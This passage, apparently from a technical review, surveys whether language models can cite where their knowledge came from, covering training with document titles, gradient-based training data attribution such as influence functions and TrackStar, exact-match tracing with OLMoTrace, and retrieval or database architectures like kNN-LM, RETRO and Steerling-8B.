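The model's other abilities seem to suffer mainly because the training text is so narrow. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained only on the fictional documents and measured perplexity on Wikipedia. Perplexity rose from 6.7 to 32.2 with no titles in the text, to 54.3 with passive indexing and to 26.5 with active indexing. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 56.0% to between 49% and 51% in all three versions.

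### Memorising a title and using it

Why does passive indexing fail, when the model trains on every title right next to its text? Huang and colleagues separated memorising an identifier from using it. They gave models trained on the fictional documents progressively less to go on, and counted how often the right title came first (in percent):

| Training | Whole document | Part of it | Question and correct answer | Question and model's own answer |
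|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive indexing | 27.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Passive, more repetitions | 74.6 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Active indexing | 95.2 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 54.2 |

More repetition nearly tripled the passive model's score on whole documents, but the model became slightly worse at citing sources for its own answers. It had learned which title follows a particular long text, and a one-sentence answer doesn't match that text. Khalifa and colleagues had found the same problem with identifiers placed at the end of a document.

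Active indexing narrows this gap by having the model practise on short statements in many different wordings, but it doesn't close it. The model could name 95.2% of the documents when it saw them whole, but only 54.2% when it had to start from its own answer. Some of those answers were presumably wrong and so pointed to no document in particular. Even so, the right title was among the model's ten most likely titles for 88.4% of its answers.

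The wording of the training text and practice with the titles both matter. When Huang and colleagues paraphrased the facts but left out questions that use the titles, the model did worse than with active indexing on a comparable amount of text. Active indexing kept improving as they added text, up to the largest amount they tried, 16 times the original.

These scores come from a collection of about 7,000 documents. When the fictional documents were mixed with all the others, citation precision on the same kind of question was 24.4%. The mixed collection gives the model many more titles to confuse, but the amount of practice text per document may also have differed.

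### Guessing the title

Wikipedia titles are usually the names of people, places or things, so a model asked where Marie Curie was born can cite "Marie Curie" without having memorized anything in the article. This is probably why the Qwen model reached 20.0% on ASQA with no indexing. In another test by Huang and colleagues, a model with a billion weights answered 34.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly but cited the right Wikipedia article for 59.6%. It often named the right article for questions it couldn't answer correctly. Good citations on Wikipedia questions are therefore weak evidence that a model has linked facts to documents.

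The fictional documents have less obvious titles. Huang and colleagues used a program to rank all 6,822 titles by how close they were in meaning to each question and its answer. The true title came 208th on average, and in more than 90% of cases some other title was closer. They then divided the questions into four groups by how easy the true title was to guess. The model's citation precision was 55.9% where the title was easy to guess and 40.0% in the hardest group. Even in that group, the true title ranked 761st on average, in about the top 11% of the list, so the topic rules out most of the wrong titles. But topic alone still leaves several hundred candidates, so to pick the right one 40% of the time, the model must have learned something about what the documents contain.

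The model still sometimes cites the wrong document because its title seems to fit the question. When asked how Boston was tackling unequal access to communications technology, it cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" instead of the correct document, which was about Boston's infrastructure programme. Other errors are harder to explain. In a sensible answer about why online communities decline as they grow, the model three times cited a document about the far right in Canada.

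The program allows only titles from the collection, so the model never fabricates a reference. A wrong citation names a real document, and a reader has to open it to discover the mistake.

### Citing from memory or from retrieved documents

Huang and colleagues call a citation internal if the model produces it from its weights, and external if it points to a document that a search program has placed in the prompt. They compared the two on the fictional documents. The external system received five documents per question. In the good condition, a search program that compares meanings chose them. In the poor condition, four-fifths of them came from a keyword search that worked badly on this collection. The table shows accuracy in percent:

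| System | Good retrieval | Poor retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| External only | 62.2 | 19.8 |
| External first, with memory if the documents seem insufficient | 62.5 | 32.9 |
| Memory and retrieved documents together | 59.2 | 36.1 |
| Perfect choice between internal and external | 70.5 | 41.8 |

With good retrieval, the external system was nearly twice as accurate as internal citation, and combining the two added only 0.3 points. With poor retrieval, internal citation did better than the external system, and combining them did better still. Internal citation therefore looks useful as a fallback when search is unavailable or performs badly. It also takes less computing per question, since the external system read about 130 times as many tokens. But internal citation requires training the model on each new document, whereas a search program can find a document as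 soon as someone adds it to the index.

The last row of the table shows how much the combined systems lose by sometimes choosing the wrong answer. With good retrieval, only the external system was right on 38.6% of questions, and only the internal system was right on 8.3%. A perfect method of choosing between them would get all of these questions right. The system that searched first chose the right answer for almost all of the questions that only the external system got right, but for very few of those that only the internal system got right.

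Khalifa and colleagues give a different argument for internal citation, that retrieval can't guarantee the model relied on the documents it was given. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues with falsified dates, none of the passages still contained the true value, yet models with 3 billion weights or more cited answers they gave from memory about as often as answers they took from the passages.

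### Does a learned citation show the origin?

The scores above measure whether the cited document supports the claim, or whether it is the document from which someone wrote the question. They don't show whether the model learned the claim from that document, even though a citation produced from the weights seems closer to a claim's origin than a search result does. A model that had already learned Marie Curie's birthplace from many web pages could learn to cite an encyclopedia entry for it, although it would have answered "Warsaw" without that entry.

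Huang and colleagues accept that the training examples with the most influence on an answer are often not the ones that state the fact. They argue that active indexing makes the two overlap, because the examples that teach the fact also contain the title. A title the model reproduces is then evidence of both where it learned the fact and what supports it. Khalifa and colleagues similarly argue that a citation is more faithful when it comes from the same model that holds the knowledge.

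This argument works best for facts with a single source. The invented people in the biographies appear nowhere else, so if a model outputs where one of them worked and the name of the right document, the fact almost certainly came from that document or a shuffled copy of it. Most facts that people ask about have more than one source.

Even the results on the less familiar sources give reason for doubt. On SciQAG, the model without the extra training on the documents scored 65.9 for answer accuracy and the actively indexed model scored 66.6, while citation precision rose from 0.6% to 32.6%. The extra training taught the model to name papers but barely improved its answers about them. The same papers may have been in its original training data, but the citation doesn't establish that. The fictional documents can't have been in that data, yet the model without the extra training still got 24.2%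 of answers right under a fairly lenient marking scheme, compared with 31.9% after active indexing. If the indexed model also gets those same questions right, only about a quarter of its correct answers depend on the documents, and the rest are good guesses, some of them with a correct citation.

The order of writing matters too. The model writes its answer first and then the citation, so

P(answer and citation | question) = P(answer | question) × P(citation | question, answer)

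The second factor depends on the words of the question and the answer. A transformer computes it the same way whether it wrote the answer or somebody typed it in. When researchers supplied the correct answer in the memorisation test, the actively indexed model named the right document 66.4% of the time, more often than it did for its own answers. It hadn't produced the supplied answers, so it can't have been reporting how it arrived at them. It has learned to recognise which document a statement fits, which means it is judging support from memory.

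Neither study tested origin directly by leaving out individual documents and training the model again.

### Coarser labels and larger training runs

Naming a whole dataset is easier than naming a single document. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 8 billion weights on five datasets, including medical conversations and questions about invented authors. Each model saw every example in two versions. In one, it learned to give only the answer. In the other, a special token came before the question, and the model learned to add a tag identifying the dataset after its answer. Developers can then add the token to a question to find out which dataset led to a bad answer.

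The models named the right dataset for about 96% of test questions. But Mo and colleagues also trained a separate model to sort the answers by dataset, and it was right about 98% of the time with only a billion weights and no access to the original models' weights. A model can therefore score 96% by recognising what a medical conversation looks like, without any record of what taught it to answer.

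In reply, the paper points to tests in which the models could answer only with a single letter. They still named the dataset reliably, while methods that compare the text of the answer did badly. This result rules out recognition from the style of the answer, but the models also saw the question and might have recognised the dataset from it. Finer labels gave better evidence of an advantage. With 199 tags, one for each invented author, the models beat every method they were compared with.

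Mo and colleagues chose not to give every training example its own tag, because they considered this too expensive and a poor match for how models learn. They leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags, making invented information seem more credible. Titles have the same weakness, because a model learns whatever label the developer attaches to the text.

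Developers have used source labels in much larger training runs, though for other purposes. *Cite Pretrain* started from 392 million tokens, while *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) put web addresses before the documents in runs of up to 100 billion. A model trained with the addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality made no noticeable difference. Fan and colleagues later found that more detailed quality scores reduced the number of tokens needed by a similar amount, so addresses aren't the only labels that can help. *MAPLE* (2026) found that addresses gave a modest but consistent gain on news questions whose answers depend on location, probably because an address often reveals the country and the newspaper.

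Putting an address at the start of a document doesn't teach a model to cite, because the model gets no practice in naming the address. In *Cite Pretrain*, too, training a model to go from source to fact helped much less than training it to go from fact to source. Gao and colleagues dropped the addresses for the last 10% of training so that the model would work well without them.

*Internalizer* (2026), a method for loading documents into a model through a small set of additional weights, labels each passage with its document and position. It keeps the labels in use after training in the expectation that they will be important for citation, but this has not yet been shown. For knowledge from ordinary training, *NanoKnow* (2026) describes finding where in the data a model learned a fact as an open research question. The largest model Huang and colleagues trained with active indexing had 14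 billion weights, so they don't know whether the method's results would keep improving, level off or get worse at 100 billion.

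## Can the origin of a claim be recovered from a finished model?

Training on document identifiers helps only if a developer plans for it before training. Training data attribution starts with a finished model and estimates which training documents a given output came from. Most methods approximate the experiment of removing one document from the training data, retraining the model and seeing how its answer changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, describe this experiment as the gold standard but infeasible, because every document needs its own training run. For the model that Chang and colleagues trained on C4, that would mean 365 million runs.

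### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if it were retrained without a particular training example, without actually retraining it. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects a fitted model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

Suppose training has brought the average loss over N documents as low as it will go. At that point the pushes of all the documents on the weights cancel out. Without one of the documents they no longer cancel, so the weights would move to a new resting point, and the loss on the claim would change with them. To a first approximation,

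change in the loss on the claim = (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ d

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- d is the gradient of the document, with one number for each weight.
- H is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight, which describes how steeply the average loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the missing push into a movement of the weights. Where the loss curves steeply, the other documents hold a weight in place and it hardly moves.
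- q is the gradient of the claim, which researchers call the query gradient. It turns the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the claim.

A positive result means that the model would give the claim a lower probability without the document. With invented numbers, take a model with two weights, a query gradient of (2, 1), and a loss that curves eight times as steeply for the first weight as for the second. N is the same for every document, so the table leaves it out:

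| Document | Gradient | Without the Hessian | With the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | (4, 0) | 2×4 + 1×0 = 8 | 2×4/8 + 1×0/1 = 1 |
| Forum post | (0, 3) | 2×0 + 1×3 = 3 | 2×0/8 + 1×3/1 = 3 |

The forum post has more influence on the claim than the encyclopedia entry, even though the entry pushes harder on the first weight, which matters to the claim. So many other documents constrain that weight that removing the entry would hardly change it.

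### Why the exact version is out of reach

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 256 million terabytes, and a computer would still have to invert the table. Researchers therefore use approximations. The crudest is to leave the Hessian out, as in the third column above. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its Hessian from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion numbers with 34 million. *TRAK* (2023) first compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and then estimates the Hessian from these lists.

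Even an exact calculation might give the wrong answer. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the model has reached a true minimum of its loss, but developers usually stop training before then. The standard fixes make the calculation possible but change the quantity it estimates. The effect of removing a single document is also hard to measure, because two training runs on identical data give slightly different models.

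In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) used a network trained to read handwritten digits, which had only 110,000 weights, so retraining it took little compute. Their method did at least as well as the others they compared it with, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.022 with the real effects of removing single examples. When they added up the scores to predict how the network would behave after training on random subsets of the data, the correlation was 0.49. The scores therefore predicted the effects of large groups of examples moderately well, but hardly predicted the effect of a single example.

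Part of the error comes from assuming the wrong training algorithm. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow the training run step by step instead of looking only at the final weights. These methods assumed plain gradient descent, but developers almost always use AdamW, which rescales each step using running averages of past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, a small language model, and from at most 0.33 to at most 0.67 for a newer model with a billion weights. These figures are much better than Ma and Nyarko's, but the test was also easier. The researchers removed an example from one training step and kept the rest of the run the same, which eliminates most of the randomness. They also needed a record of the run.

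Redundancy is another problem, because documents that repeat a well-known fact matter as a group but hardly matter individually. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that adding up these documents' small scores doesn't necessarily give the effect of removing the whole group. They also distinguish between the effects of removing a document, giving it slightly more weight, and changing the whole mixture of training data. An estimate of one of these effects doesn't justify a conclusion about another.

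### TrackStar and the full training collection

Earlier studies of large models had searched only a small sample of the training data. Chang and colleagues searched all of C4 for their model with 8 billion weights, using a method they call TrackStar. For each passage, the program computes the gradient and divides every number in it by the typical size for that weight, so that a few unusually large numbers don't dominate. It then compresses the 8 billion numbers to 65,536, each a random mixture of the originals. This loses detail but roughly preserves how well two gradients line up. The program then applies a correction based on an estimated Hessian, which also reduces the influence of whatever all the test questions have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length. A passage's score is the dot product of its compressed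 gradient and the claim's.

The program computes each passage's gradient once and keeps it for all later questions. The size of this index follows from the numbers above:

365,000,000 passages × 65,536 numbers × 4 bytes = 95.7 trillion bytes

The index takes up 95.7 terabytes if a terabyte is a trillion bytes. The paper gives 87 terabytes, which is the same size if a terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, a common definition in computing. C4 takes up about 0.64 terabytes when stored at four bytes per token, so the index is about 150 times as large as the text. A collection of 15 trillion tokens, with passages of the same average length, would need an index of nearly 9,000 terabytes.

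*LoRIF* (2026) describes a way to shrink each compressed gradient further by storing it as the product of two short lists. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which builds on *LoRIF*, uses this method to store 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. *LoRIF* reports tests on models with up to 70 billion weights, but the largest set of candidates had 3.8 million examples, about 1% of the number of passages in C4.

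Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which an average of 2.5 stated each fact, and then all of C4. To measure support, they used the mean reciprocal rank. A method gets 1 for a fact if the first passage on its list supports the fact, 1/2 if the first supporting passage comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these values over all facts. To measure influence on the model, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, averaged over the top ten passages.

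| Method | Wikipedia: support | Wikipedia: change in probability | C4: support | C4: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 is a keyword search formula from the 1990s. It ranks passages higher when they contain more of the query's words, and it gives rare words more weight. Gecko is a model that compares the meanings of texts.

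TRAK's score rose from 0.001 to 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 wrong candidates per fact, as earlier studies had done, so a small test can make a method look much better than it is. They attribute the low score mainly to the way TRAK computes its gradients and to its failure to scale them to equal magnitude. Without that scaling, methods of this kind tend to pick long, irrelevant passages because long passages have large gradients.

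BM25, a keyword search method, was clearly better than TrackStar at finding passages that support a fact. But BM25 takes no account of the model and would return the same list for one that had never seen any of the passages, so its results can't show where a claim came from. The passages TrackStar found raised the probability of the right answer more than BM25's did. They also raised it more than the sentences known to state the fact, which raised it by 0.52%. This suggests that the documents that support a claim are often not the ones that move the model towards it. The difference shrank as the models grew and trained on more text.

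The influence score does favour TrackStar, though. Training on a passage moves the weights along that passage's gradient, so the effect on a claim depends on how well the passage's gradient lines up with the claim's. TrackStar ranks passages by much the same quantity. The score also measures what a passage would add to the finished model, which may differ from what it contributed during training.

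Berdoz and colleagues got a very different result with a similar score that counts both increases and decreases in probability. They trained a small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and had it write whole sentences. With ten passages per sentence, TrackStar's choices changed the sentence's probability by 8.9%, random passages by 8.8%, and BM25's by 57.0%. They left out TrackStar's adjustment for the test questions, which may explain some of the difference.

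Their own method reverses the procedure. They briefly train one copy of the model towards its own output and another away from it, then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. These passages changed the probability by 77.7%. They also ran the gold-standard experiment on four sentences from a second model, trained on literary texts. Removing the passages their method chose and retraining raised the loss on those sentences more than removing the passages chosen by TrackStar, BM25 or Gecko. Four sentences are a small sample, but few other studies of language models check their rankings by retraining.

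### Influential sentences that don't state the fact

Sindlinger and colleagues retrained on a larger scale. They trained one model on Wikipedia and a second on Wikipedia without the sentences that stated the tested facts. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they cut every sentence they could find that named both Warsaw and Poland. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions and counted a fact as learned only if the model picked the right answer for all three wordings of the question.

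The first model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text covered well enough. The second model lacked 261 of these, so roughly 60% survived the removal of the sentences that seemed to teach them. The filter probably missed some sentences, and a model can sometimes guess a capital or a birthplace from other facts it has learned. But a list of the sentences naming both entities would not have been the origin of the surviving facts in the strict sense, because the second model produced those facts without them.

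Sindlinger and colleagues then tested influence functions on the facts that did disappear, because they could be fairly sure the removed sentences had mattered for those. At most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences named both entities, and at most 35% did in a similar experiment with other text. With a method closely related to EK-FAC, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences named only one of the two entities, and 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Some of the sentences with one name may have helped, since a model that often reads "Paris" becomes more likely to answer "Paris". The fragments seem more like a side effect of scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. The models were small, and the researchers trained each only once.

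Gradients also reflect the form of a text, sometimes more than its content. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. They then measured how closely the gradients aligned, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same direction). Questions from different benchmarks scored about 0.4 when they shared an answer format, while questions from the same benchmark scored about 0 when their formats were of different kinds. By this measure, a trivia question and a mathematics problem that both end in "B" look related, but two versions of the same trivia question, one ending in "B" and the other in "True", do not. The experiment used short examples of the kind developers use for fine-tuning, so the effect may be weaker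 for ordinary web pages.

### Why repetition dilutes the evidence

Real collections differ in too many ways to show why a method fails. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that let them change one thing at a time. They further trained an existing model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents they wrote. They varied N, the number of documents per fact, and measured recall, which here means the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranks in its top N.

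When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The larger number of documents can't by itself explain the fall, because there were 50 facts and a random ranking would score about 0.02 however many documents each fact had. The other gradient-based methods, including TrackStar, stayed below 0.35 throughout. When the researchers added documents that imitated the wording of the test questions but described irrelevant functions, TRAK's recall dropped to about zero. BM25 did well in all these tests, because the name of an invented function is an ideal keyword.

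Yu and colleagues traced the failures to the way these methods score a document. A document's gradient is the average of the gradients of its tokens, but usually only a few tokens carry the fact. For example, in an article of 100 tokens, "Warsaw" might score 10 for the claim about Marie Curie's birthplace and every other token 0, for an average of 0.1. A football report in which every token gets a meaningless score of 0.2 would rank higher.

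The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −log(p / (1 − p)). At a probability of 50% the factor is 0.5, and at 99% it is 0.01. A model that has learned a fact well predicts the tokens that state it with confidence, so those tokens add almost nothing to the document's score. More repetition presumably makes the model more confident still. Chang and colleagues noticed something similar in C4. For the most common facts, fewer of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, perhaps because the model had learned it early and the gradients had shrunk by the end of training.

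The proposed fix computes gradients from the log-odds loss, which removes the factor 1 − p, and averages only the highest-scoring tokens of each document, for example the top ten. In the invented example, the Curie article then scores 1.0 and the football report still scores 0.2. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, the simplest gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, the log-odds loss alone raised it to 0.35, and the two together raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the combination improved average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, with TrackStar gaining the least.

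The improvement partly carried over to real text. Yu and colleagues took a model trained further on Wikipedia abstracts, removed the documents that each method ranked highest, and retrained it. A larger drop in accuracy on the facts means the method had found documents the model depended on. With the largest number of documents removed, accuracy fell by 8% under the original TRAK and by 40% under the version with log-odds. It fell by 30% under the original EK-FAC and by 46% under the version with both changes. Selecting the top tokens made little difference here, so almost all of the gain came from changing the loss.

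All the answers in the main benchmark were one token long, and the models learned the facts in a short additional round of training. The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and someone tracing a real claim has no list of correct documents for tuning that number. Still, Matlin and colleagues describe a case that also suggests tokens are the better unit. Researchers trying to make a model less toxic removed the 10% of training documents with the highest influence scores, and toxicity fell by no more than 10%. When they instead acted on particular tokens during training, it fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

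### Exact matches in the training text

OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built for the open OLMo models, needs only the answer and the training text, not gradients. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds.

The speed comes from sorting. Before anyone asks a question, a program lists every position in the training data and sorts them by the text that follows each one, like words in a dictionary. To look up a phrase, the program goes to the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Even with 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

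When a user wants to trace an answer, the program does the following:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the stretches made up of the rarest words, about 23 of them for an answer of 458 tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
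5. It ranks the documents by BM25, using the question and the answer as the query.

In a test with 98 conversations, the answers averaged 458 tokens and the search took about 4.5 seconds. In one example, an answer says the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlights the phrase, shows training documents that contain it, and gives the original web address for most of them. In another example, a step in the model's solution to a competition problem appears word for word in the mathematics examples from its later training.

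A match proves that the words were in the training data. If the phrase is long and unusual, the model may well have copied it. A short factual phrase is weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the fact from documents that word it differently and then composed a common sentence itself. Removing the matching documents might leave the answer unchanged, as it did for most of the facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment. A matching document also may not support the claim. For example, a page that reads "It is a myth that the tower was built for the 1962 fair" contains most of the same words as a claim that the tower was built for the fair.

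The search also misses any source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source first.

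### Access to the training data

Every method in this section needs the training documents. BM25 and OLMoTrace search their text. Influence functions also need the model's weights to compute a gradient for each document. The reverse method of Berdoz and colleagues starts from the output but still computes the loss on every training passage. Methods that follow the training run also need a log of the batches and copies of the weights from many points during training.

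Outsiders can get all this for a few open models such as OLMo. Most companies keep their training data private, so a user of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't trace an answer in any of these ways. The companies could do it internally. Ma and Nyarko envision a developer calculating in advance how each source affected the weights and then, for example, paying a newspaper according to its influence on each answer. The newspaper would have to take the developer's word for the amounts unless an auditor could also see the data. Ma and Nyarko have so far tested the method only on the network that reads handwritten digits.

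## Would a different architecture keep track of its sources?

Some language models keep part of their knowledge outside their weights, in separate entries such as passages, phrases or database records. A developer can record which document each entry came from, giving the model a source to cite. But all of these models also draw on knowledge in their weights, so how much of an answer they can cite depends on how much of it comes from the entries.

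### Nearest-neighbour language models

In *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues gave a trained transformer a store with one entry for every token in a collection of text. Each entry pairs the token with a list of 1,024 numbers, computed by the transformer, that represents the words before it. If the collection contains "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", one entry pairs "Warsaw" with the numbers for "Marie Curie was born in".

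Before the model writes a token, the program finds the 1,024 entries whose numbers are most similar to those for the text so far. Each entry votes for its own token, and closer entries count for more. The votes give every token a probability, which the program mixes with the transformer's own:

P(token) = λ × P_store(token) + (1 − λ) × P_network(token)

The best value of λ was 0.25 on WikiText-103, a benchmark of 103 million tokens from Wikipedia. If the store gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.8 and the network gives it 0.4, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Of this, 0.2 traces to stored text and 0.3 comes from the weights.

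In a real example from the paper, the word to predict is "Carmen", which follows "as Micaela in Bizet's" in a sentence about a singer who first performed in an opera in Pavia in 1909. The store gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624 and the network gave it 0.167. With λ at 0.25, the combined probability is 0.281, and 55% of that comes from the store. The largest contribution, almost a third of the total, comes from one stored sentence about the operas that Gustav Mahler brought to a theatre. Influence functions can't divide up a prediction this exactly.

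But the sentence about Mahler doesn't support the claim about the singer. It only shows that Bizet wrote an opera called *Carmen*, which was enough to predict the next word. The model searches the store once for each token, so a ten-token claim draws on up to 10,240 entries, and perhaps none of them contains the whole claim.

The exact shares don't establish where the answer came from either. The network had trained on the text in the store, so the sentence about Mahler may also have contributed to the network's 0.167. If the network ranks "Warsaw" first without the store, deleting every stored mention of Curie's birthplace may leave the answer unchanged. The network's weights also determine which entries count as similar.

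In another experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues trained the network on only 100 million tokens and gave it a store of about 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a network trained on all 3 billion tokens. This version separates the two kinds of knowledge better, because about 97% of the stored text never affected the weights.

### Reading stored passages inside the network

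*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, short for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, which looks up passages instead of single tokens. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches the store for similar chunks and fetches each one along with the 64 tokens that follow it in its document. A small extra network processes these passages, and some layers of the main network attend to the result while the model writes the next chunk. Retrieval-augmented generation instead puts the passages in the prompt.

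A version of RETRO with 7.5 billion weights correctly answered 45.5% of the factual questions in a test called Natural Questions. A separate search program gave it 20 Wikipedia passages per question, so it didn't search its own store. An ordinary transformer of about the same size, given no documents, correctly answered 30.4%.

RETRO can cite the passages it retrieved, and Borgeaud and colleagues note that users can inspect and change them. But the network combines the passages with information stored in its weights over many layers, so users can't read off how much each passage contributed, the way they can with a nearest-neighbour model. To find out whether a passage affected the output, a user has to remove it and run the model again. Information also carries over from earlier chunks, so with ten passages per chunk, the tenth chunk of a text may depend on as many as 90 passages.

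RETRO also stores a lot of knowledge in its weights. With retrieval switched off, it did only slightly worse than an ordinary transformer. Another system that reads retrieved documents scored 51.4% on Natural Questions. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that future work look for ways to make RETRO rely more on the passages it retrieves.

RETRO's best scores came partly from copying. On WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 22.96 with an ordinary transformer to 3.92 with RETRO and its full store of nearly 1.8 trillion tokens, partly because the store contained some of the test text. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well RETRO predicts new text. But copied text is the easiest to cite, because it matches the source passage.

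### Building text from copied phrases

*Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that writes by copying words and phrases from a collection of documents. It uses an index of numerical representations to find ones that fit the text so far. On WikiText-103, it wrote better text than standard models according to automatic and human evaluations. Developers can switch to another collection without retraining the model.

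Every copied phrase has an exact location in a document, but the model's weights determine which phrases it joins. The model could copy "Marie Curie was born in" from an encyclopedia and "Paris" from a travel guide. The resulting claim would be false even though each part had a source. A citation for the whole claim needs a document that supports the combination, and the copying process doesn't include a check for one.

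### Keeping facts in a database

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep specific facts out of the weights by storing them in a database. Their models are also called limited memory language models. Each database record has an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Marie Curie", "birthplace" and "Warsaw".

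To build the database, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then used the results to train a smaller model. The smaller model marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced 54.6 million records, and inserted a database lookup into the text before each fact. When the language model was trained on this text, the loss excluded the tokens of the returned values, so the model learns to look up Curie's birthplace but gets no practice in predicting "Warsaw". When it writes an answer and reaches a lookup, it pauses, sends a query to the database and continues with the value it gets back.

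The table gives scores in percent for models with 382 million weights. The first test measures the share of facts in a generated biography that are supported by a trusted source. In the second, the model completes short factual statements, and an answer counts as right if the missing word is among the first five words it writes.

| Model | Biographies | Short statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
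| Trained with the database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Same model, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |

On biographies, the model with the database came close to Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, which scored 34.0. But with its database switched off, the model still completed 38.5% of the short statements. Some of those answers may be good guesses, and others may be facts that the marking process missed, so the model stored them in its weights. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

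For facts that do come from the database, this design gets closest to a citation that shows both what supports a claim and where the model got it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on facts about invented authors by deleting the records for 5% of the data. A statistical test then couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never trained on those facts. An investigator can delete a record without retraining the model, and so check directly whether an answer depended on it.

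The three fields don't include the document the fact came from. A developer could add a fourth field for it, since the marking process can record which document it is reading. A well-known fact would then have a list of documents. But the citation would cover only the value, not the rest of the sentence the model writes. A model could look up the year of Curie's second Nobel Prize, get the correct answer, 1911, and then wrongly write that she won the physics prize that year. The search also accepts approximate matches, so it may return the wrong record. And many claims, such as an explanation of why an experiment failed, don't fit into three fields.

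Developers could also separate the weights, with one part of the model for each data owner. Switching off a newspaper's part would show whether an answer depended on that newspaper, provided the shared parts hadn't also learned from its articles. It wouldn't show which article the answer depended on, because ordinary training within that part would still add up the gradients of all the newspaper's articles.

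### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to the prompt, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data. A March post, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), promises to trace harmful outputs to the "specific training documents that shaped" them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's 2026 technical report, makes the much weaker claim that the method finds training text that resembles the output, but doesn't establish that this text influenced it.

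Most of what is new in the architecture concerns concepts. Just before the model chooses a token, it breaks its internal state into about 33,000 labelled concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets", about 100,000 that it learned on its own during training, and a remainder. Only a linear step follows, so each token's score is an exact sum of their contributions. On text held back from training, the concepts accounted for more than 84% of the contributions. But a concept is a topic or a style, and training shapes its numbers from many documents at once, as it does any other weights, so the figure doesn't mean that 84% of an answer can be traced to training documents.

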